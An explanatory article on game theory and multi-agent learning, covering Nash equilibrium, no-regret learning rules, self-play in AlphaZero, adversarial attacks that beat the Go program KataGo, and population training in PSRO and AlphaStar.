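# Multi-agent learning in game-playing AI and the solution concepts that explain it

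## What does it mean to learn in a game, and what is a solution concept?

Multi-agent learning is the study of players who all adapt to one another at the same time. The players can be people, animals, firms or computer programs. Game theorists have worked on the subject since 1951, when George Brown proposed a procedure for computing good strategies through repeated play. Computer scientists joined them in large numbers in the early 2000s. Programs that use their methods have beaten leading human players at Go, poker, StarCraft and Stratego. But players who learn against each other often don't reach the outcomes game theorists first expected, and researchers disagree about what should count as a solution instead.

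### Games and best replies

To specify a game, one lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three actions each. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the negative of each entry, so the two payoffs always add up to zero and the game is called zero-sum. A game without this restriction is general-sum.

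A player may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. If the row player uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the column player uses $y$, player $i$ expects

$$u_i(x,y)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b} x(a)\,y(b)\,u_i(a,b).$$

A best reply to $y$ is any strategy that maximizes this number for the player replying. Suppose the column player throws Rock 40% of the time, Paper 35% and Scissors 25%. Paper then earns the row player an average of 0.15 a round, Scissors −0.05 and Rock −0.10, so the best reply is to play Paper every time. The payoff from mixing is a weighted average of the individual actions' payoffs, so some pure action is always among the best replies.

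The standard small example of a general-sum game is the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

### Equilibrium, and when it is a guarantee

A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each game the outcomes counted as its solutions. The best known is the Nash equilibrium: a choice of strategy for every player such that none gains by changing only their own. In symbols, $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $x_i$,

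$$u_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;u_i(x_i,x_{-i}^*),$$

where $x_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided players may randomize.

Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players throw each action a third of the time. The battle of the sexes has three, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) works out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning. Both players going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. In the third, the row player picks Opera with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3, which makes each player indifferent between the two venues. They end up at different venues 5/9 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is worse than either would get in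 the other two equilibria.

Two-player zero-sum games have a property that makes equilibrium much more useful. Suppose the row player must announce a mixed strategy and the column player replies knowing it. The most the row player can secure is $\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y)$. If the column player must announce first, the row player gets $\min_y \max_x u_1(x,y)$. Replying second looks like an advantage, and with pure strategies it is one, since whoever sees the other's throw wins at rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 removes the advantage once players can mix:

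$$\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y)\;=\;\min_y \max_x u_1(x,y)\;=\;v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. A row player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to earn at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. The player therefore does not need to predict how the opponent will play.

None of this holds in the battle of the sexes. A row player who follows the mixed equilibrium expects 2/3 if the column player does the same, but only 1/3 if the column player always goes to the football. The row player's safest strategy is to choose the opera with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average whatever the column player does. If the row player goes to the opera because of one equilibrium and the column player goes to the football because of another, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine (2007) point out in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*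 that Nash himself recognized that, outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium requires some way of coordinating what the players expect of each other.

### Games with hidden information

Many games take several moves, and in some of them a player must act without seeing everything that has happened. Game theorists draw these games as trees. Each node is a decision or a chance event, each branch is an action or a chance outcome, and the payoffs are at the tips.

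Kuhn poker is about the smallest example worth solving. Two players each ante one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second can check, which leads to a showdown for the antes, or bet, and then the first player folds or calls. A second player who holds the queen and sees a check cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two nodes of the game tree form one information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player has to act with the same probabilities at both.

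Each player has six information sets (three cards times two betting situations), with two actions at each. That gives each player 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, so the game fits in a 64-by-64 table. Under equilibrium play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Each additional information set with two actions doubles a player's number of pure strategies, so the table would be too large to use for any real form of poker. Programs instead store one probability distribution over actions for each information set, which loses nothing if players never forget what they have seen and done.

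### How far a strategy falls short

The value of a zero-sum game gives a natural yardstick for a single strategy. The exploitability of $x$ is how much it loses, relative to the value, to an opponent who plays the best reply to it:

$$\mathrm{expl}(x)\;=\;v-\min_{y}u_1(x,y).$$

Always throwing Rock has exploitability 1, the worst possible. The 40–35–25 mixture has exploitability 0.15, because Paper wins an average of 0.15 per round against it, and the uniform mixture has exploitability 0. For general-sum games, or games with more than two players, researchers add up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. This sum, called NashConv, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

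Regret concerns a history of play, and needs no knowledge of the game's value. Let $a_i^t$ be the action player $i$ took in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ the actions of the others. The external regret after $T$ rounds is how much more the player would have earned by playing the single best fixed action throughout:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\;=\;\max_{a'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

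Say the opponent throws Rock, Rock, Paper, Scissors, Rock, and the player throws Rock all five times. The player's total is 0. Throwing Paper every time would have earned 2, so the regret is 2, or 0.4 a round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero whatever the others do. The comparison assumes the opponent would have made the same five throws if the player had thrown Paper from the start, which is a strong assumption when the opponent is paying attention.

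### Three learning rules

Fictitious play is Brown's 1951 procedure. The player keeps a count of what the opponent has done, treats the frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best reply to it. If $b^s$ is the opponent's action in round $s$,

$$\hat y^{\,t}(b)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbf 1[b^s=b],\qquad a^{t+1}\in\arg\max_a\,u(a,\hat y^{\,t}),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After the five rounds above, the player believes in 60% Rock, 20% Paper and 20% Scissors, and throws Paper. This is also the action with the best record in hindsight, and always will be, since both calculations use the same counts. Fudenberg and Levine note that, with a suitable prior, fictitious play is what a rational Bayesian would do if convinced that the opponent draws actions from a fixed but unknown distribution.

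Multiplicative weights is a gentler rule. The player keeps a probability on every action and multiplies each by a factor that grows with what the action would have earned:

$$x^{t+1}(a)=\frac{x^t(a)\,e^{\eta\,u(a,y^t)}}{\sum_{b}x^t(b)\,e^{\eta\,u(b,y^t)}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the player's probabilities change. If the player starts with probability one third on each action and faces the 40–35–25 opponent with $\eta=0.1$, one update moves the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors to 0.330, 0.338 and 0.332.

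Now let the step size shrink towards zero. For small $\eta$ the exponential $e^{\eta u}$ is close to $1+\eta u$, so the change in $x(a)$ over one round is close to $\eta\,x(a)\,[u(a,y)-u(x,y)]$. Measure time in units of $\eta$ and the rule becomes a differential equation, the replicator dynamic:

$$\dot x(a)=x(a)\,\big[u(a,y)-u(x,y)\big].$$

An action's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's current average payoff. Biologists use the same equation for a population in which types that do better than average multiply. Garrido-Merchán also cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin showing that a crude form of trial-and-error learning, in which a player repeats what has worked, follows this equation in the limit of small steps.

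Policy gradient is the rule that carries over most directly to neural networks. The player's strategy depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, and the player nudges them in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest:

$$\theta_i^{t+1}=\theta_i^t+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}u_i(x_{\theta_1^t},\dots,x_{\theta_n^t}).$$

A network with millions of parameters can follow this rule by estimating the gradient from sampled games. In the simplest case, each action has one parameter $\theta(a)$, and $x(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta(a)}$. The update then adds $\eta\,x(a)[u(a,y)-u(x,y)]$ to $\theta(a)$. Multiplicative weights is equivalent to this update without the factor $x(a)$. For an action the player now uses 1% of the time, $\theta(a)$ therefore moves a hundredth as fast as under multiplicative weights, so policy gradient is slow to raise the probability of an action the player has nearly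 stopped using.

All of these rules produce a sequence of strategies, and the output of a run can be either the last iterate $x^T$, which is the strategy in use at the end, or the time average $\bar x^T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x^t$. The two can differ greatly. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wants a match. After twenty thousand rounds the frequency of heads was 0.5025, close to the equilibrium of one half. But fictitious play picks a pure action every round, so the strategy in use always had an exploitability of 1. The last iterate and the average also differed under multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors. The strategies started near the uniform equilibrium, but with a step size of 0.1 they had drifted well away from it after two thousand rounds, and one player's probability of Rock had fallen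 from 0.4 to 0.138.

### Why the target moves

A player using any of these rules faces an opponent who is also learning. Against a fixed opponent, this would be an ordinary learning problem: fictitious play would estimate a fixed distribution ever more accurately, and policy gradient would improve a fixed objective. In the battle of the sexes, while the column player goes to the opera, the opera is worth 2 to the row player and the football is worth 0. Once the column player switches to the football, the opera is worth 0 and the football is worth 1. The row player's earlier estimate of the opera's value is then wrong, and more data from before the switch makes it worse. This problem is especially severe for programs that train on stored records of earlier games, because the opponents in those records have since changed. Also, no single quantity has to improve as everybody learns, because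 a step that raises one player's payoff may lower another's.

A learner can also move the target on purpose. Three computer scientists at Stanford, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate this with a general-sum game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up whatever the column player does. But a row player who always plays Down teaches an attentive column player to answer with Left, and earns 2 a round, while one who always plays Up teaches the column player to answer with Right, and earns 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning alongside other agents cannot be separated from teaching. Low regret does not indicate good teaching, since the row player who repeats Up against Right has a regret of 1 every round but earns more than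 the one who repeats Down and has no regret.

How much a player gains from teaching opponents depends on the setting. Fudenberg and Levine describe large populations in which strangers meet at random and see only their own matches. A player there has almost no influence over future opponents, so maximizing the current payoff and ignoring teaching is nearly optimal.

### Three jobs for a solution concept

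People use a solution concept in at least three ways: to predict where a group of learners will end up, to give an algorithm a target to compute, and to score a finished agent by measuring how far the agent is from a solution.

In two-player zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium serves reasonably well for all three purposes: predicting what learners will do, giving them a strategy worth computing, and measuring how good a strategy is. This is probably why it took people some time to notice that the purposes were different. The average play of many learning rules approaches equilibrium, so equilibrium is a sound prediction of average play. An equilibrium strategy is worth computing because it guarantees a player at least the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures distance from equilibrium by how much less than that value a strategy earns against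 a best-responding opponent.

In the battle of the sexes, Nash equilibrium works poorly as a prediction, a target and a score. The game has three equilibria, so the concept does not predict a single outcome. It is also an ambiguous target because, as Garrido-Merchán observes, the same player could receive a payoff of 2 or 0.67 when a program has "converged to a Nash equilibrium". NashConv gives all three equilibria a perfect score of zero, including the one in which the players usually fail to meet. Weaker concepts, such as correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared signal, suit these three uses to different degrees. Some are easier for learners to reach but are not what a designer would want.

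Shoham and colleagues describe the 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants and was won by a local lawyer who said he read his competitors' minds. The uniform strategy, which plays each move with equal probability, has zero exploitability, but it also averages zero against every opponent, however foolish, so it does not win tournaments. Fudenberg and Levine were unimpressed by the example. They replied that somebody has to win and that the winner need not be playing an equilibrium strategy; what matters for prediction is whether the population as a whole looks like an equilibrium. Both points seem right, since one is about how a single entrant should play and the other is about what an observer should expect of the population.

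### The question nobody had stated

In their 2003 survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager wrote that the fundamental flaw in the field was "unclarity about the problem". Their main example was a line of work extending Q-learning, a method by which a single agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The single-agent update uses the maximum of those values, which Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q replaces with the payoff of a Nash equilibrium. The convergence proofs then covered only games closely resembling zero-sum games or games in which everyone has the same payoff, and where several equilibria existed, the players needed outside help to choose the same one. Shoham and colleagues attributed these difficulties to the choice of equilibrium as the goal, arguing that a Nash equilibrium strategy, unlike a max-min strategy, does not prescribe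 what a player should do.

The later article, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2007 with a set of replies, made the argument general. Researchers were pursuing several goals, rarely said which, and so could not compare results. It distinguished five:

1. **Computational.** Learning is a way to compute properties of a game, such as an equilibrium. Brown proposed fictitious play for this purpose. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, cautioned that direct algorithms are often faster, and that learning is most useful when the rules of the game are unknown or no direct method exists.
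2. **Descriptive.** The aim is a model of how people, animals or organizations actually learn, and the test is agreement with their behaviour. In some settings surprisingly simple models without any foresight predict it, according to Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*.
3. **Normative.** The aim is to find out which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, treating the choice of a rule as a move in a larger game.
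4. **Prescriptive, cooperative.** A designer controls all the agents and wants them to adapt to each other well, as in the decentralized control of a large system. Equilibrium hardly comes into it, because the agents are not free to deviate.
5. **Prescriptive, non-cooperative.** The aim is an agent that earns a high reward against a stated class of opponents. Reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

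Shoham and colleagues objected to work that fitted none of these, in which a researcher invents a learning rule, proves that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in certain games, and stops there. They still saw a use for equilibria, and wrote that the simpler the game and the longer the players repeat it, the more instructive its equilibria are.

Fudenberg and Levine agreed with most of this, including that convergence to equilibrium is a poor reason to be interested in a learning rule, but they ranked the agendas differently. For economists, the central task is prediction, which includes saying when play will resemble an equilibrium and what to expect when it never settles. They therefore had little use for the normative agenda, which assumes that the players' learning rules start out in equilibrium with each other and so assumes what a theory of learning was supposed to explain.

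The roboticist Peter Stone raised a different objection in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007). He thought the whole list was too closely tied to game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes decisions ten times a second on incomplete information. This is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of identifying any of its equilibria with the methods of the time, and modeling it as a game did little to help anyone build a team. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, doubted that the agendas could be kept separate. With the replicator dynamic, the same calculation that describes how learners' strategies change also gives the equilibria where they settle.

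Tuyls and Parsons are right that one piece of mathematics can serve two purposes, but researchers still need to say which purpose a given result is meant to serve. Almost twenty years later, Garrido-Merchán still describes the critique as unanswered for general-sum games. He advises naming the target first and choosing the measurement to suit it: exploitability for the value of a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv for a Nash equilibrium among several players, and, for a team of agents, the gap to what a central planner could achieve. His list omits the payoff a program earns against its own training partner because, outside team games, that payoff describes the pair rather than the program.

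## How does playing against itself make a program strong?

Self-play means training a program on games against current or past copies of itself. It needs no human teacher, and the opponent improves as fast as the program does, so the games stay close enough for the program to learn from them. But results from these games only show how the copies play against each other, so predicting how the program would do against other opponents requires other evidence.

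Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used self-play in the 1950s to train a checkers program. The program scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. One copy, called Alpha, kept adjusting its weights so that its immediate score for a position came closer to the score it reached by looking several moves ahead. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed until Alpha proved stronger, then copied Alpha's. The program became a better-than-average player.

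In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a neural network in place of the weighted sum in his backgammon program TD-Gammon. After each move, the program shifted its estimate $V$ of the winning chances towards the estimate it made one move later,

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big],$$

and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, information about who won travels backward from the final positions to the early ones. After about 1.5 million games against itself, TD-Gammon played close to the level of the best humans, and experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its choices. Backgammon probably made this easier than most games would, because the dice push the players into a wide variety of positions even when both always choose the move they rate highest.

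### AlphaZero's loop

Chess and Go have no dice, and a single overlooked reply can ruin a position that looks good, so programs for these games need to search ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It starts from random play and is given only the rules.

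AlphaZero has one neural network, with parameters $\theta$. For a position $s$, the network produces a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf p$, and a forecast $v$ of the result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win:

$$(\mathbf p,v)=f_\theta(s).$$

Before choosing a move, the program explores possible continuations, building a tree of positions one at a time. On each pass it starts from the current position and keeps following the move $a$ with the highest value of

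$$Q(s,a)+k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. Here $N$ counts earlier visits, $Q(s,a)$ is the average forecast from the positions explored after move $a$, and $k$ is a constant. A move scores well if it has worked out so far, or if the network favours it and the search has hardly tried it. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that forecast to update the averages along the path. When the search is over, the share of visits each move received gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol\pi$, then does the same for the other side.

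Once a game has ended with result $z$, the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but in 800 visits the search tries them 200, 560 and 40 times. Then $\boldsymbol\pi$ is (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) and the middle term is 1.09. It would fall to its minimum, 0.75, if the network matched the search exactly, so training raises the second move's probability from 0.3 towards 0.70. The next search starts from better probabilities and can concentrate its visits on more promising lines, which gives the network a better target to copy.

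This is Samuel's idea with a much better learner. The search is usually more accurate than the network's first guess because it uses forecasts for positions closer to the end of the game, and sometimes reaches finished games, where the rules determine the result.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers objected to the conditions of the chess match, which included a fixed minute per move and little memory for Stockfish. The same team reported in *Science* in 2018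 that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish under tournament time limits. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general method could also be strong, since earlier chess and shogi programs relied on knowledge specific to each game.

### Why full information helps

Take a pile of stones from which two players alternately remove one or two, where whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones wins at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with a winning pile. Four and five are wins, since the player can leave three, and six is a loss. Continuing in this way gives the value of every pile:

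$$V(s)=\max_a\big[-V(s_a)\big],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three, and it works even if the opponent knows it.

The same argument applies to any finite two-player zero-sum game in which players take turns and see everything. Each position has a value, which can be worked out backward from the end of the game, and there is an optimal strategy that never randomizes. Nobody can do the full calculation for chess or Go, but AlphaZero's network can be thought of as approximating these values, and each search as extending the backward calculation by a few moves.

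In poker, by contrast, a player cannot always work out the value of a position from what comes after it, because the value also depends on how often the opponent bluffs. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player checks with a queen and the second player bets. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, while folding loses 1. If the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction $q$ of the time, calling is better when $q$ is above one third and folding is better when it is below. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack exactly one third of the time, so randomness is part of good play.

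Still, self-play may not find an optimal strategy, even when one exists. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and training visits a tiny fraction of them. If both copies misjudge some type of position in the same way, neither has much incentive to steer the game there, so the mistake can persist through millions of games.

### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary in games against it, using data only from the adversary's own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game, so they started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger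 ones as the adversary's win rate rose. Later in training, they also gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary. It used a different trick, which the team describes on its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

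At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet it lost 97.3% of its games to this adversary. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each side plays black and white equally often, the value of the game is zero by symmetry. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, a player that loses 97.3% of its games averages −0.946. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.946 out of a possible 1, almost as bad as always throwing Rock, even though it would have beaten any professional playing normally. The adversary could query KataGo's network, which a human opponent cannot do, but exploitability is defined by an opponent who knows the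 strategy. The trick also worked without that access. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the trick was under way. The updated program soon beat the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and trained KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network,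 which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table also includes a figure from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. In each row, the attacker had trained specifically against that version or a close relative.

| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
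| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| May 2024, further positions added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
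| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and human players could easily have defended against them. In one new attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

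The defences did help. A new attacker trained only against the final version of KataGo from the nine rounds won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But KataGo learned to handle the particular rings it had met and did not reliably recognize the next kind.

The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a player whose only opponent shares its misjudgement is rarely punished for it. That seems the best explanation so far, though they did not test it by training a comparable program another way. A lack of randomness does not explain the weakness either, since Go has an optimal strategy that uses none.

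### Strength that goes round in a circle

The adversary that beats KataGo is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat it convincingly in one of the team's published *Human games*. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search modelled Wang as if he were KataGo, but other amateurs beat it too. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary.

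Strength is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. Rating systems assume something close to this. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a number $R$ and predicts that A scores against B at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Giving each player a single rating can't describe a cycle. Rock, Paper and Scissors would all end up with the same rating, so the formula would predict an even contest between Rock and Paper, even though Paper always wins. A rating averages a player's results over whichever opponents it happened to face, so it can't show that a particular opponent beats that player every time.

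A match in July 2026 shows how large the gap between ordinary and worst-case strength still is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, in which he also had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He avoided complicated fighting and won by solid territorial play. His win was surprising because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap. Pelrine could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and win, even though the best human needs two stones to compete with KataGo at ordinary Go.

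In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get better, with most of the cycles at middling levels of skill. If so, cycles would cause few problems for self-play among the strongest players. Wang and colleagues point out that the KataGo cycle fits this view poorly, because it includes both a program far stronger than any human and one that a novice can beat.

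### Whom should a program train against?

Cycles are a problem for training as well as for measurement. A learner that trains only to beat its latest opponent goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the learner gets no stronger overall. An obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents, but the designers then have to decide how much the learner should play against each.

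The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, has a precise answer for two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a short list of actions for each player and solves the small game in which only those actions are allowed. An "oracle", meaning a procedure that finds best replies, then looks through all the actions of the full game for the best reply to that solution. If the reply does better than the small game's value, the method adds it to the list and repeats. Here is rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from Rock:

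| Round | Actions on the list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best reply in the full game | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | one third each | all equally good | 0 |

In round 2, the small game contains only Rock and Paper. Paper is never worse than Rock, so the equilibrium is Paper against Paper. In round 3, no reply earns more than zero, the game's value, so the method stops. It has found an equilibrium of the full game because neither player has a better reply in that game. The method always stops in a finite game because each round that doesn't end it adds at least one new action.

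Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for the double oracle method, which ends up listing every action. If the game had a fourth action that lost to the other three, the method would reject it as a reply and leave it off the list. In a large game whose equilibrium uses few of the available strategies, the method can find that equilibrium after listing only a small fraction of them.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to games with far too many strategies to list. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of complete policies, each usually a neural network that can play the whole game. The list starts with a policy that moves at random. PSRO plays the listed policies against each other to estimate a table of their average payoffs, called the meta-game. A component called the meta-solver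 turns this table into a probability for each policy. PSRO then holds the policies fixed and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new network against opponents drawn with those probabilities. It adds the network to the list, estimates the missing payoffs and repeats the process.

The meta-solver is where a solution concept comes in. Suppose the list in rock-paper-scissors contains Rock and Paper, in that order:

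- A meta-solver that always picks the newest policy chooses Paper as the opponent, so the new policy is Scissors. The next opponent is then Scissors, the reply is Rock, and the process goes round forever. Lanctot and colleagues note that this procedure, iterated best response, is a special case of PSRO.
- A meta-solver that picks evenly among the policies chooses half Rock and half Paper. Paper earns 0.5 against this mixture, Scissors 0 and Rock −0.5, so the new policy is a second copy of Paper. If duplicates count separately, this is fictitious play, and the mixture approaches one third each over many rounds.
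- A meta-solver that computes a Nash equilibrium chooses Paper, which brings in Scissors. The next mixture is one third each, and PSRO is finished.

All three train against the same two policies and use the same reinforcement learning. They differ only in the solution concept they apply to a two-by-two table.

In a zero-sum game with two players, Nash equilibrium is a sensible choice because every equilibrium of the table has the same value. In the battle of the sexes, the meta-solver would also have to pick one of the three equilibria, and a player who trains against a partner going to the opera learns something different from one whose partner goes to the football. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) lists versions of PSRO that replace the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium or with α-Rank, a ranking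 based on how learning behaves in the long run. Each version is designed to converge to the solution concept its meta-solver uses.

PSRO has practical weaknesses too. With $k$ policies for each of $n$ players, the table has $k^n$ entries, and the program must estimate each one from simulated games. The guarantee also depends on finding true best replies, whereas reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones. If training misses an attack like the ring in Go, PSRO can stop while its policies are still vulnerable to it. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge the lack of guarantees but report that approximate replies work well in practice.

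### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's best-known use of a population was in AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each can see what the other is doing only within range of their own units. Each plays one of three races with different units. The game's strategies counter one another: an early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and the investor outgrows the defender.

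Vinyals and colleagues (*Nature*, 2019) first trained AlphaStar's networks to imitate human games. This alone put the program above about 84% of ranked players. They then placed the networks in a league with three kinds of learning agent and regularly added frozen copies of each to the pool of opponents.

DeepMind wanted to make the main agents strong, and there was one for each race. They played about a third of their games against the current main agents and most of the rest against frozen copies from the whole league. DeepMind sampled these copies with a weight of $(1-w)^p$, where $w$ is the learner's win rate against the opponent and $p$ is a positive constant. With $p=2$, an opponent that the learner beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time. A main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would therefore soon face it again.

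Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents and did not have to be good against others. The league periodically reset them to the human-trained network so that they would find new strategies. League exploiters trained against the league as a whole to find strategies that no agent in it could handle. In effect, DeepMind ran attacks like the one on KataGo throughout training and gave the main agents the chance to respond.

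The league is related to PSRO, but it weights opponents by a rule of thumb instead of computing an equilibrium from a payoff table. The rule seems to have worked. In DeepMind's comparisons, plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions.

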